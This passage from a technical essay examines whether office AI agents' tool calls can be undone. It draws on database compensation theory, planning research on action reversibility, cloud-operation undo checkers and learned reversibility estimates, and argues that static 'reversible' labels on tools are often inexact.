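*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) expresses such rules formally, as dependencies between transactions. Under a begin-on-commit dependency, one transaction can't start until another has committed, which stops the shop from refunding a charge that never went through. Under a force-commit-on-abort dependency, one transaction must commit if another aborts. In a saga, this means the refund has to succeed once the order as a whole has failed.

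The basic scheme assumes that every step has a compensation. Some steps have none, so later designs classify steps as compensatable, pivot or retriable and arrange them accordingly.

### Three ways to undo a deposit

Database researchers distinguish three kinds of undo, which a bank balance can illustrate. An account holds 100. Transaction T adds 20, and then someone else's transaction, W, adds 5. The balance is 125 when the bank discovers that T was a mistake.

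The bank could restore the saved value. It recorded a balance of 100 before T ran, so it would write 100 back, and W's deposit would disappear along with T's. This method doesn't require knowing what T did, because a copy of any record is enough to restore it. But it is correct only if nobody else has changed the record in the meantime. Databases ensure that with locks, but a shared drive that several people edit usually doesn't.

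The bank could instead apply the inverse operation and subtract 20. The balance becomes 105, as if T had never run. This works because additions and subtractions commute, meaning they give the same result in any order. Gray describes a version of IBM's IMS database that used this fact to reduce waiting for locks, and says no one knew how far the technique could be generalised.

Subtracting 20 no longer fully undoes T if W adds 5% interest instead of a fixed 5. The balance after both transactions is (100 + 20) × 1.05 = 126, and subtracting 20 leaves 106. Without T, the account would have held 100 × 1.05 = 105. The extra 1 is interest on T's deposit. The correct adjustment is to subtract 21, but the bank can work that out only if it knows that interest was paid between the deposit and its reversal.

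Compensation, the third kind, is for cases where a person or program has already acted on the result. Suppose that, in the version where W adds 5, a program V issues a gift voucher when a customer's balance reaches 120. V runs after T, finds a balance of at least 120 and issues the voucher. Subtracting 20 corrects the balance but leaves the voucher valid. A compensating transaction would subtract 20 and then deal with the voucher, perhaps by cancelling it.

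| What the bank does about T | Final balance | Voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Writes back the saved value | 100 | Still valid |
| Subtracts 20 | 105 | Still valid |
| Subtracts 20 and cancels the voucher | 105 | Issued, then cancelled |
| Nothing, because T never ran | 105 | Never issued |

Even the best of the three remedies can't undo everything, since the customer may have seen the voucher before it was removed. The remedies also differ in how much a developer can prepare in advance. The developer of a deposit tool can arrange for saved copies and write a matching withdrawal, but can't know that a bank using the tool will later start a voucher scheme.

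### Comparing with a run that never happened

W and V are both dependent work. In the formal theory, one transaction depends on another if it reads a value that the other has changed, unless the change was aborted or overwritten before the read. W counts because adding 5 to a balance involves reading it, even though W would have added 5 whatever the balance was. For an agent's calls, the definition has to be broad enough to include a colleague reading a file and mentioning its contents in a meeting.

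Once there is dependent work, an undo is better judged against a hypothetical run that starts from the state before T and includes all the dependent work, but never includes T or its compensation. Simply restoring the state before T would return the balance to 100 but lose W's deposit.

Let *S* be the starting state, D the dependent work and C the compensating transaction. Let X(*S*) be the state after T, D and C have all run, and Y(*S*) the state after a run of D alone. The compensation is exact if

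X(*S*) = Y(*S*)

In the balance example with only W as dependent work, both sides are 105. Once V is included, X(*S*) contains a voucher and Y(*S*) doesn't, so subtracting 20 is no longer exact. If nobody has used T's result, D is empty and Y(*S*) is *S*, so the test requires exact restoration.

Two conditions are enough to guarantee exactness when transactions run one at a time, or with the same effect as if they did. The first is that C cancels T when it runs immediately afterwards. The second is that C commutes with D. The proof takes one line:

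T, D, C = T, C, D = D

The first step swaps C and D, which is allowed because they commute. The second removes T and C, which cancel when they are next to each other. Subtracting 20 commutes with W's deposit of 5, but not with 5% interest. It doesn't commute with V either, because if the subtraction came first, V would find a balance below 120 and issue nothing.

Zhai and colleagues' formula for a reversible action contains only the first of these conditions and omits what anyone else does between the action and its undo. An action can satisfy the formula and still, an hour later, be impossible to undo exactly. A tool's developer can check the first condition because it concerns only the tool and its inverse. The second also depends on D, which doesn't exist until other people have done something with the result.

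Exactness is often more than anyone needs, so researchers also defined weaker standards. One requires only that X(*S*) and Y(*S*) stand in some chosen relation. A useful choice is that any important rule, Q, that would have held without T must also hold after the compensation:

Q(Y(*S*)) ⇒ Q(X(*S*))

A weaker standard still compares the outcome with the hypothetical run record by record, but it requires some records to match exactly and others only to satisfy the chosen relation.

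An airline booking shows what the rule-based standard permits. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the airline has rejected 10 requests so far. T reserves the last five seats. Another customer asks for three and is rejected. Then T's customer cancels, which brings the flight back to 95 reservations, but the count of rejected requests is now 11. Without T, the second customer would have got the seats, leaving 98 reservations and 10 rejections. Reservations don't exceed seats in either case, so the cancellation meets the standard.

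A program could apply a general rule for compensation without knowing anything about banks or airlines. Records that no dependent work changed go back to their old values. Records that only dependent work changed stay as they are, and records that both T and dependent work changed keep only the dependent work's changes. For the bank, this gives a balance of 105 and leaves the voucher in place. For the airline, it gives 95 reservations and 11 rejections. The rule is consistent and easy to state but, by design, it does not undo T's indirect effects.

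The theory therefore means that nobody can guarantee a proper compensation for an arbitrary transaction regardless of what happens between the transaction and its undoing, though many static labels seem to imply such a guarantee. A system can restrict what others may do with a result that might be withdrawn, or it can accept weaker guarantees and more complicated compensations.

### A record of one particular execution

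A static label describes every call of a tool, whereas a compensating transaction works from the record of one execution. Gray proposed that each nested transaction return "the name and parameters of the compensating transaction" when it runs, and that the system log these. For the travel agent, the log would contain an instruction to cancel a particular reservation on a particular flight, since knowing that reservations can be cancelled isn't enough to cancel one.

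Even and Spelt, in *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, complain that researchers often write the compensation for an operation *a* as *a*⁻¹, a notation that "ignores any operation parameters, results, and side effects". Zhai and colleagues use the same notation. In the database Even and Spelt studied, which stores diagrams made of nodes and links, each undo method receives the original call's arguments and return value.

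One of their methods, `addIncomingLink`, adds a link to a node and returns true if it added the link or false if the link was already there. The undo method removes the link only if the returned value was true. Without this check, undoing a call that had changed nothing would delete a link that an earlier call had added.

The office agent's `add_to_group` has the same problem. If Priya already belongs to the finance group, adding her again has no effect, but "undoing" the call by removing her takes away access she already had. A tool that returns "done" whether or not she was already a member doesn't give the agent enough information to undo its call safely. This is easy to fix, because the tool only has to report whether it changed anything, but the developer has to add this before the call runs.

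Sometimes the record also has to cover what other people did. Suppose a table holds four numbers with an average of 10. T adds the number 20, and a reporting program then calculates the average of all five, which is 12. If T aborts, the database could run the report again, but that may be slow for a very large table. A compensating transaction can instead delete the 20 and correct the average directly:

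(5 × 12 − 20) / 4 = 10

To do this, the database needs a record that the report ran, that the report included the 20, and where the result was stored. It has this record only if it logs reads as well as changes. Many office systems record edits better than they record reads. If the shared drive doesn't record who opened the budget, nobody can tell from its log whether Priya read it.

Gray describes a proposal by Davies and Bjork for a database that would record every use of every result, so that a correction could spread to each transaction that had relied on the wrong value. Graham Wood of the University of Newcastle showed that this dependency information grows exponentially. That growth and the expected poor performance discouraged most people who considered the idea.

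### Compensations that fail

Researchers require a compensating transaction to be persistent, which means that once it starts, it must eventually finish. The database can always abandon an ordinary transaction and roll it back, but a compensating transaction runs because something has already gone wrong, and stopping it halfway may leave the data in a condition that nobody planned for. After a crash, the system has to resume the compensating transaction from a saved point or run it again from the beginning. Its designer also has to make sure that no error in its logic can stop it.

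Repeating an undo can do further harm. Gray prevents this by giving each record a version number, which the undo operation checks before changing anything. If the record already has the right version, the operation does nothing. Without a similar safeguard, an agent that reverses a mistaken refund, loses its connection and tries again may charge the customer twice.

A database that controls all of its own data can almost guarantee that a compensation will finish, but the office agent can't, because its compensations often depend on someone else. Charging a customer again after a mistaken refund may fail because the card has expired or the customer objects. A developer who labels `refund_payment` as compensable is therefore predicting that a different call will succeed at a later date, and that call may need another company's approval.

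Colombo and Pace found that designs handle failed compensations differently. Some treat the failure like any other, which may trigger a larger compensation for the surrounding piece of work. Others treat it as a special case with its own handling code. In several formal languages, a compensation can also have its own compensation, though Colombo and Pace say that real examples rarely, if ever, need this. In their bookshop example, the software notifies a human operator when a compensation fails.

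Gray's last resort is similar, with the compensating transaction sending a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admits that this may not seem very satisfying, but argues that it improves on the manual methods common at the time, because the system at least tracks what it has done and what remains to be undone. Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's call would want to know whether "compensable" means an automatic reversal or a message of this kind, since the second depends on how well the person who receives it handles the problem.

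### Returned goods

Even when a compensation has a complete record and cannot fail, someone has to decide what it should do. When a customer returns something to a shop, for example, the record of the sale gives the price, date and payment method. But the sale may also have led the shop to order a replacement from its supplier and add the customer to its mailing list, and the shop must choose whether to reverse those steps too.

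The shop's policy determines what happens next. The shop may give a full refund or only store credit. It may cancel the supplier order or keep it, depending on how well the item is selling, and it may or may not take the customer off the mailing list. Two shops could record identical sales with identical software and still undo them differently. If the developer had labelled the sale tool "reversible", the label would be true of the stock count in both shops, but true of the customer's money only in a shop that gives full refunds.

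Undoing an action should clearly undo some of its consequences too. If a passenger cancels a flight, the airline should also cancel the special meal they ordered. The airline may then give the seat to someone on the waiting list, and a passenger who cancelled by mistake can't simply have it back. An undo, like any other action, can be difficult to undo because other people start relying on it.

Butler, Hoare and Ferreira (2005), in *A trace semantics for long-running transactions*, include this element of judgement in their description of compensation. A long transaction may interact with the real world, which no system can save and restore, so the programmer provides a compensation that returns the world to "an acceptable approximation" of its earlier state. In their example, a bookshop charges a customer for several books, finds that one is out of print, refunds that book and sends a letter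 of apology. Most people who wanted a novel would accept that, but a student who needed the book for an exam the next morning might not accept the same compensation.

### Proofs about undo

A mathematical proof that one operation undoes another would be the best basis for a static label, because it could cover every argument and every starting state. Even and Spelt set out to produce such proofs. They observed that researchers often assumed compensations were correct but had paid little attention to defining or checking them. Nine years earlier, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz had published guidelines for compensating transactions. Under the first guideline, a transaction followed immediately by its compensation should change nothing. According to Even and Spelt, the three researchers introduced this condition and then assumed that it held.

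Their diagram database had 27 methods, nine of which were undo methods. They translated the methods into logic and gave them to Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks proofs. Isabelle proved all nine undo methods correct without human help. The proofs took from about 5 seconds, for renaming an item, to about 107 seconds, for creating a link.

This supports static labels, but the proofs cover only an undo that runs immediately after the original call. The method for renaming an item returns the old name, and its undo method writes that name back. If an agent renames "Draft" to "Final" and a colleague then renames it "Final, approved", undoing the agent's call restores "Draft" and overwrites the colleague's change. Even and Spelt were still working on rules to cover operations that run between a call and its undo.

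The proofs also depend on what counts as a difference. They compare the objects that existed before the call, so they ignore a newly created object that nothing refers to any more. Even and Spelt left out input and output operations, because these interact with an outside environment and can't be compensated. They had also written the original methods with undo in mind, in a language without some of the features that make programs hard to analyse. Even so, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every pair of operations whether one undoes the other.

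Butler and colleagues studied whole transactions made of many compensable steps and introduced a framework for proving that such a transaction either completes or has no overall effect. The proofs assume that any action followed by its compensation cancels out. Butler and colleagues concede the "unrealism of this abstraction" and advise engineers to make sure that failures with less desirable compensations are rare. The proofs establish that the system will run the right compensations in an appropriate order, but the programmer is responsible for making sure that each one repairs the damage.

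In 2011, Colombo and Pace found similar assumptions throughout the field. Every account of correctness they compared assumed that compensations succeed, and they identified actions that can't be completely compensated as a subject for future research. As far as they knew, only one of the three main approaches to checking particular systems had been implemented and applied to realistic examples. That approach reduces each run to the set of completed actions, so it can confirm that the bookshop never books a courier for an order unless the payment succeeds, but not that the payment came first.

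A fixed label could be reliable even with dependent work if an organisation built all of its transactions from a fixed library of routines, each paired with a routine that reverses it. Its engineers could then prove, or test for every combination, that each reversal works whatever the other transactions do. This is feasible inside a single database whose owner controls every program that uses it. In an office, however, the agent shares its files and customers with people whose actions aren't limited to a library of routines.

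## Why the same call can be reversible in one state and not in another

Database researchers mostly studied how to undo work that had already run. In automated planning, the branch of AI in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, researchers ask before anything runs whether an action can be undone. A developer has to label a tool at that same stage. A planning program needs the answer because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end, a state from which the program can no longer reach its goal. A 1997 program for controlling spacecraft, cited in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016), had an early gate based on reversibility, which allowed irreversible actions only to repair failures.

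### Actions as functions

In the simplest planning models, a state is the set of facts that are true, such as "Priya belongs to the finance group". An action *a* has a precondition, which must hold before the action can run, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. Running it in state *s* gives the state

*a*[*s*] = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

and every other fact stays as it was. Each starting state leads to exactly one result, so an action is a function from states to states.

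*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an action schema, which has parameters such as a package and a truck, from a ground action, which has particular objects in their place. A tool resembles an action schema. Filling in its arguments gives something like a ground action, and a call applies that ground action in a particular state.

An action is reversible in a state *s* if some sequence of available actions, π, leads back there:

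π[*a*[*s*]] = *s*

*On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) brings several older definitions into a single framework that extends this idea from one state to many.

| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reversible in a set of states *S* | Each state in *S* where the action can run has an undo sequence, which may differ from state to state |
| Universally reversible | The same, where *S* contains every state |
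| Uniformly reversible in *S* | One undo sequence works for every state in *S* where the action can run |

An action is plainly reversible if every state has an undo sequence, even if the sequence differs from state to state. It is uniformly reversible if the same sequence works in all of them. Most people who read "reversible" on a tool probably expect both universal and uniform reversibility, meaning that one undo sequence always works.

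Daum and colleagues give an example of an action that is reversible, but not by one fixed sequence of steps. A satellite switches off an instrument. Switching it on again erases its calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target, recalibrate, and turn back to its original direction. That direction varies, so the undo plan has to branch on it.

All of these definitions also depend on which other actions are available. If the company takes `remove_from_group` away from the office agent, the agent can no longer undo its calls to `add_to_group`, even though that tool hasn't changed.

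### Adding Priya to a group

Suppose the boundary includes only the finance group's membership list, and let *m* be 1 if Priya is on it and 0 if she isn't. The tool `add_to_group` sets *m* to 1 whatever its value was, and `remove_from_group` sets it to 0. There are two cases:

Priya was not a member: 0 → add → 1 → remove → 0

Priya was already a member: 1 → add → 1 → remove → 0

Removing a user is the correct way to undo `add_to_group` only if she wasn't in the group before the call. If she was already a member, the call changed nothing and the correct undo is to do nothing. Each starting state of the membership list can be restored, so the call is universally reversible with respect to that list. It isn't uniformly reversible, because no single sequence of actions works for both states. A developer could therefore correctly label the tool "reversible" with respect to the list, but an agent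 that relied on the label and called `remove_from_group` would sometimes do harm by removing someone who was already a member.

No additional tool could fix this, because of a general fact about uniform reversibility. Suppose that π undoes *a* from every state in *S*, and that *a* sends two of those states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, to the same result. Then

*s*₁ = π[*a*[*s*₁]] = π[*a*[*s*₂]] = *s*₂

so the two states were the same state all along. A uniformly reversible action therefore never sends two different states to the same result. Adding Priya does exactly that.

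Any tool that overwrites something can also produce the same result from different starting states. After an agent changes a customer's phone number, the record contains only the new number, so the old one can't be recovered from it. Undoing the change requires saved information about the prior state. If *k* different states can lead to the same result, that information must distinguish *k* possibilities, which takes log₂ *k* bits. In Priya's case, one bit is enough to record whether the call changed anything. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, and undoing a deletion generally requires a copy of the file.

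Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* to get a test that needs only the action's definition. If an action changes a variable that its precondition doesn't mention, states that differ only in that variable "collapse" into one, so no policy can guarantee a return to the original state.

An action can pass this test and still be irreversible. A truck that drives down a one-way road arrives with its cargo and fuel record intact, and different starting states still lead to different results. But the driver can't undo the trip if no road leads back.

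*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) shows that an action that changes only variables in its own precondition is universally and uniformly reversible if and only if it has an undo sequence that involves only the variables in that precondition. In the paper's example, a truck drives from A to B along a one-way road, and other roads lead from B to C and from C back to A. Returning through C always undoes the trip, whatever packages are in the truck or at the depots.

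The paper then adds a rule that a location must be free before a truck can enter it. The way back now depends on whether another truck is parked at C, but the precondition for driving from A to B doesn't include that condition. The same truck could make the same trip on two days and be able to return by that route on only one of them.

### Uncertain outcomes

The same tool call can have different outcomes, because a connection may drop or a payment may fail. Med and colleagues allow an action to have several possible outcomes and replace the undo sequence with a policy that chooses each action based on the current state. An action is weakly reversible if following the policy has a chance of restoring the starting state, whatever the action's outcome. It is strongly reversible if following the policy is certain to restore that state eventually.

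The guarantee of strong reversibility assumes that each possible outcome of an action has some chance of occurring every time the action runs. An undo that sometimes fails harmlessly can therefore still count as strong, because the agent can keep trying. For example, loading or unloading a package may fail and leave it where it was, but repeated attempts will eventually succeed.

An action may be only weakly reversible if a failed undo causes damage. Med and colleagues describe airing a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window may break it, and the model contains no way to mend it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. Adding a safe way to close the window, which requires the door to be shut first, makes the action strongly reversible. The office agent's refund is like the first version, because the new charge that would restore the balances may never go through.

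Strong reversibility doesn't imply uniformity, as a coin toss shows. Someone who saw heads before tossing the coin can keep tossing until heads comes up again, and likewise for tails. But a person who walks in after the toss doesn't know which face to stop at. As with Priya, an undo exists in every case, but choosing the right one requires a record of the earlier state.

### How hard it is to find out

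Finding an undo sequence is a planning problem in which the action's result is the start and the original state is the goal. Any planning problem can also be turned into a question about reversibility by adding an artificial state, an entry action that leads from it to the problem's starting state, and an exit action that leads from any goal state back to the artificial state. The entry action is reversible exactly when the original problem has a solution. Checking reversibility is therefore at least as hard as planning, which is hard in general.

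*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how hard it is to check weak and strong reversibility. Morak and colleagues did the same for action schemas in 2026.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is a ground action with certain outcomes reversible in every state that fits a given description? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it universally and uniformly reversible? | PSPACE-complete, or NP-complete if the undo sequence's length is polynomially limited |
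| Is an action with uncertain outcomes weakly reversible, uniformly or not? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it strongly reversible? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Is it strongly and uniformly reversible? | EXPTIME-hard, and in NEXPTIME |
| Is an action schema reversible, for a fixed set of objects? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Is an action schema reversible, for any objects and any description of the states? | Undecidable |

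A program can check a proposed answer to an NP problem quickly. PSPACE problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method for the hardest of them can take exponential time. EXPTIME problems take up to exponential time, and EXPSPACE problems take up to exponential memory. For NEXPTIME problems, checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The exact difficulty of the strong uniform case is still unknown.

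These results describe the worst case. They almost certainly rule out a program that can read the definitions of any toolset and quickly label each tool correctly, but a developer with four office tools can usually label them after a few minutes' thought. The undecidable case matters little here, because it arises only when the description of the states can be any sentence of first-order logic, and nobody would describe an office that way.

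### An argument against static labels

With these definitions, the case against static labels is a short argument:

1. A static label depends on the tool alone, so it is the same for every call of that tool.
2. A label is exact for a tool only if it matches what someone could do about every call that can arise.
3. For some tool, two calls that can both arise differ in whether someone can undo them.
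4. Therefore no static label is exact for that tool.

The argument is valid, since one label can't equal two different values. Premises 1 and 2 are close to definitions, so the conclusion depends mainly on premise 3, a claim about particular tools in particular places. That premise is true of `delete_file` on a drive that keeps copies of only some folders, but false of a tool that returns the current time.

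Waghmare and Sufi found a real case in Git, a widely used version control program. Their draft registry marked Git's commit tool, which records a set of changes, as exactly restorable because a documented command undoes the last commit. In their tests, that command didn't restore everything if the agent had committed while a merge of two versions was pending. They say another way to recover may exist, but the result is still evidence against labelling the tool as restorable by that command in every state.

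The group example supports premise 3 in a less obvious way. On paper, `add_to_group` is reversible from both states, but that label leaves out whether the agent can tell which way back to take. This matters because the function U describes what a particular person or agent can do. Suppose the tool reports whether Priya was already a member, and the agent receives the reply to one call but loses the reply to another when the connection drops. It can safely undo the first call but not the second, even though the tool, the arguments and the membership list were identical.

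The argument doesn't show how many tools are affected, and a company can make premise 3 false by controlling which states can arise. If the company's drive keeps every deleted file and the agent can always restore them, every deletion on that drive is reversible. The label "reversible" then describes the tool and the drive together, and would have to change if the company moved its files elsewhere.

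### A label for the worst case

One reply is that a label needn't be exact to be useful. Rank the three values of U by severity, with exact restoration as 0, compensation as 1 and no remedy as 2, and give each tool the highest value that any of its calls can have:

W(*t*) = max U(*c*), over every call *c* of *t* that can arise

W is the lowest label that doesn't understate how hard any call to the tool is to reverse. A gate that sends every call to a tool whose W is 2 to a person for review will therefore never let a call through on the false assumption that someone can undo or compensate for it.

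This is a good reason to use worst-case labels, but whether a call can be reversed still depends on the state in which it is made. "No remedy" on `delete_file` means only that some deletion may be permanent, so a person who sees the approval request can't tell from the label whether deleting this particular file can be undone.

The guarantee also holds only if the maximum covers every call that can arise, so omitting a single state breaks it. Waghmare and Sufi reduce this risk by keeping a tool's most severe class whenever the arguments are missing or don't match a rule. They also advise that a rule for lowering the class should describe a narrow form known to be safe.

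Worst-case labels are likely to be most informative when the people who run the system write them. The developer of a general file server must allow for customers whose drives keep no copies, so the only safe label for its deletion tool is "no remedy". A company that installs the server on a drive with version history has fewer cases to allow for and may be able to justify a milder label.

### Tools that need only one recipe

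Another reply is that many tools are uniformly reversible, and a static label is exact for those. Morak and colleagues give the example of loading a package onto a truck. Unloading undoes it for every truck, package and location, so a single check establishes reversibility for the whole schema.

They also prove that if one ground action of a schema is universally and uniformly reversible, so are all the others. A developer labeling a tool therefore needs to work out the undo for only one representative call. This holds provided that different parameters always stand for different objects, which rules out, for instance, a transfer from an account to itself. The undo is also much easier to find, because the search involves only the few facts in the action's precondition.

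Med and colleagues measured how common such actions are in 20 standard planning domains, which are small artificial worlds such as Elevators and Tire World. Averaged over the domains, 34.8% of ground actions were at least weakly reversible from every state by a single policy, and nearly all of those were strongly reversible. Another 33.5% had at least one outcome that nothing could undo, whatever the starting state. The method did not place the remaining 31.7% in either group, although it proved that most of them had no single policy guaranteed to work.

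For about two-thirds of these actions, the starting state made no difference to whether they were judged reversible, so a fixed label would be right. That is a larger share than one might expect from the argument against static labels. However, the method classified every action in seven domains but fewer than 3% in Blocks World, where a robot stacks blocks. The domains are also much simpler than an office, since nothing happens in them unless the agent acts.

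Whether an action is uniformly reversible always depends on the model. As Morak and colleagues point out, unloading undoes loading only if the truck hasn't moved in the meantime. Someone must also have the authority to unload. For the office agent, a proof about the membership list doesn't cover what Priya read. A developer who relies on this reply has to specify the model's boundary and the other available tools, which a one-word label can't do.

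### Splitting a tool by its starting state

A developer can also replace a tool that isn't uniformly reversible with narrower ones that are. Chrpa and colleagues prove that this works for any action that is uniformly reversible in the states that fit some description. They define a new action with the same effects and make the description its precondition. The new action is universally and uniformly reversible because it can run only in those states. In the truck example, where C may be occupied, they define a version of the drive that can run only when C is free.

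In the office, the company could replace `add_to_group` with `add_new_member`, which returns an error if the person is already in the group. Removing the person then restores the list after any successful call. Similarly, a tool that changes a phone number could take the old number as an argument and return an error if it doesn't match the record. Each call would then contain the prior state, and repeating it with the two numbers swapped would undo the change.

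This is the most constructive of the three replies, because it produces labels that are both static and exact. But the labels are exact only because the software checks the precondition on every call, which means it still has to look at the state each time. Some states are also hard to check. A tool called `delete_backed_up_file` would have to verify that a usable backup exists, and a file server may have no way to do that.

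Splitting a tool by state can also go too far. Chrpa and colleagues note that one can divide the states in which an action is reversible into groups, each with its own undo sequence. In the extreme case, every state has its own group and its own tool. An agent would have to know the exact state to choose a tool, so the labels would save it no work.

### Undo checks for cloud servers

Administrators of Amazon's cloud service create, stop and delete virtual machines and disks by calling functions, much as an agent calls tools. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) describes an undo system built for these administrators because the method used in sagas, running inverse operations in reverse order, didn't work there. For example, if an administrator sets a rule that keeps at least four machines running when only two are, the service starts two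 more. Terminating those two doesn't undo the change while the rule is in force, because the service replaces them.

The system records the state at a checkpoint. When an administrator wants to go back, a planning program searches for a sequence of operations that leads from the current state to the recorded one. In one example, an administrator terminates a running machine that had a fixed internet address. The undo takes three steps: undelete the machine, start it, and attach the address again. Undeleting is possible only because the system had intercepted the termination and marked the machine as deleted instead of actually terminating it.

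The same researchers then tried to work out in advance which operations someone could undo. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a positive result from their check as a "formal guarantee" that any sequence of calls to the approved operations can be reversed. In a talk on this work, *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (2013), they explained that starting a machine doesn't exactly reverse stopping it, because properties such as a temporary internet address may not come back. An administrator therefore has to list the properties that matter, and an operation may pass the check for one list and fail it for another.

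Weber and colleagues offered the check in two forms. The offline form considers an operation in every situation, before anyone uses it. Checking 35 operations meant solving 1,330 planning problems, which took 11 seconds. The results are in effect static labels, valid until someone changes the list of properties. The researchers regarded this form as much stricter than necessary, because it includes situations that may never occur. The online form checks an operation just before it runs and only in the current situation, which is what the administrator needs to know about. It is slower because the software must first query the state of the cloud.

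In 2016, Daum and colleagues, including Weber, reported that the offline check couldn't guarantee that an operation was reversible. To keep the number of cases manageable, it assumed that every fact an operation didn't touch was false, so it could miss a state in which the undo would fail. It also wrongly concluded that starting a machine was irreversible, because it considered impossible states in which a stopped machine still had an internet address. After someone added the missing rules by hand, the check gave the right answer for every operation in the system it was built for, even though it still couldn't guarantee reversibility.

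Daum and colleagues solved this problem by treating the starting state as unknown. Their program searches for one undo plan that can include observations and branch on the results, as the satellite's plan must. This avoids listing the states one by one, which would be infeasible in larger problems. In their tests on standard planning problems, an average of 174 facts were relevant to undoing an action, so there could be up to 2¹⁷⁴ combinations. On the cloud operations, their method took little more time than the older check and found the missing rules automatically.

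It did less well on some of the standard problems. In one domain, every action was reversible in every state that could occur, yet the program classified many as irreversible because it failed to exclude the impossible states. Anyone who computes a worst-case label has the same difficulty, because leaving out a possible state makes the label unsafe, while including an impossible one may make it needlessly severe.

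Daum and colleagues also studied a weaker property, rectifiability. An action is rectifiable if someone can always return to a state at least as good as the original, meaning that every fact that was true before is true again, even if other facts are now true too. They argue that this is probably more relevant in practice than exact undo, and it is easier to check in their model. But this definition assumes that additional facts never do harm. Under that assumption, adding an outsider to the finance group needs no undo, so rectifiability would be a poor standard for permissions.

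### Learned estimates of reversibility

Planning programs need someone to write down what each action does. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, researchers have instead tried to estimate reversibility from experience. They too treated it as dependent on the state.

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return to the start, so that people wouldn't have to reset a robot after every attempt. The system also learned to estimate how well the return policy would do after a given action in a given state. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the system abandoned the attempt and went back. The same movement could therefore be allowed in the middle of a table but trigger a return near the edge.

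Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, from 2018, measures how much an agent has reduced what it can still reach. Let R(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, γⁿ if getting there takes *n* steps, where γ is a number slightly below 1, and 0 if the agent can't get there at all. If *s* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing, the penalty is

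d(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(R(*b*; *y*) − R(*s*; *y*), 0)

where the sum covers every state *y* in *S*.

Suppose an agent deletes a file, the only two states are "present" and "absent", and γ is 0.9. If there is no backup, the agent can't get back to "present", so the reachability of that state falls from 1 to 0. The reachability of "absent" rises, which adds nothing to the penalty, so the penalty, averaged over the two states, is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the agent can restore a backup in one step, the reachability of "present" falls only from 1 to 0.9, and the penalty is 0.05. The same call therefore has ten times the penalty when there is no backup.

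Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) estimated reversibility without rewards or labelled examples by training a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. A whole vase always comes before a broken one, so the network learns to predict that order with high confidence, which suggests that breaking is irreversible. An open door may come before or after a closed one, so the network's predictions are little better than chance.

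An estimate of reversibility learned from training runs depends on what happened in those runs. If nobody restored a file in them, deletion will look permanent even where backups exist. An agent that learns from its own mistakes in an office may also have to lose some files before it finds out which deletions are permanent.

Kang and colleagues later cited both planning and reinforcement learning as foundations for treating reversibility as a matter of degree. Their gate for tool-using agents searches for an undo path before each call. They describe any path it finds as "an auditable structural hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed".

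## How undo is lost after the call

A call that is reversible when it runs may not stay reversible. If the office agent deletes a file on Monday, whether anyone can restore it on Friday depends on how long the drive keeps deleted files, what other people have done since, and who is trying to restore it. These are the variables *d*, *h* and *p* in the function U.

### Three ways recovery ends

In fault tolerance, the study of how systems keep working when parts fail, a recovery point is a moment to which a process can return. Several processes can return together only if their recovery points are consistent. If the office's customer records go back to Monday but its orders stay at Tuesday, some orders will belong to customers who are no longer on record. Researchers call the most recent consistent set of recovery points a recovery line. Colombo and Pace report three ways to lose a recovery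 line and call each one a commitment.

An interaction commitment happens when two processes with no common recovery line interact. Suppose the office agent emails a supplier to order 400 chairs when the company wanted 40. The company can restore its own records to their state before the email, but not the supplier's, and the supplier may already be loading a lorry. In Colombo and Pace's example, a bookshop can roll back freely until it places an order with an outside shipping company.

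How much an interaction matters depends on how the other party uses what it receives. Colombo and Pace describe an early scheme in which a process uses shared data in one of three modes: reference only, dependent or committed. Suppose the agent publishes a wrong price. A visitor who glances at the price list doesn't care whether it changes later (reference only). A colleague drafting quotes from it will redo them if someone explains the mistake (dependent). A customer who has bought at that price won't give it up (committed), so the company has to negotiate or accept the loss. The agent made the same call in all three cases, and the company may not know which kinds of reader it had.

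An explicit commitment is deliberate. Keeping many recovery points takes a lot of resources, so someone decides to discard the old ones, as when a company sets its shared drive to empty the trash after 30 days. Some systems discard recovery data much sooner. In one design that Colombo and Pace describe, software that has recovered from a failure runs an acceptance test and discards the data it would need to go back if the test succeeds. A coding agent that deletes its backup after its tests pass does much the same thing. If the tests check only that every price is a number, a wrong price can pass them and become permanent when the agent deletes the backup.

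An accidental commitment happens when an unexpected event damages the recovery data. For example, a disk might fail, or an agent clearing space might delete an `old_copies` folder that held the only record of last week's files. Routine maintenance can also have this effect. Replit, whose AI agent builds apps for users, warns that after someone changes a database's credentials, the database's earlier history may no longer be viewable, even within the recovery window.

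People can plan for explicit commitments because providers publish most retention periods. Accidental ones are harder, since a damaged backup looks like a good one until somebody tries to use it. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, begins its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* with the warning that "a backup you have never restored is unverified".

### How long the windows are

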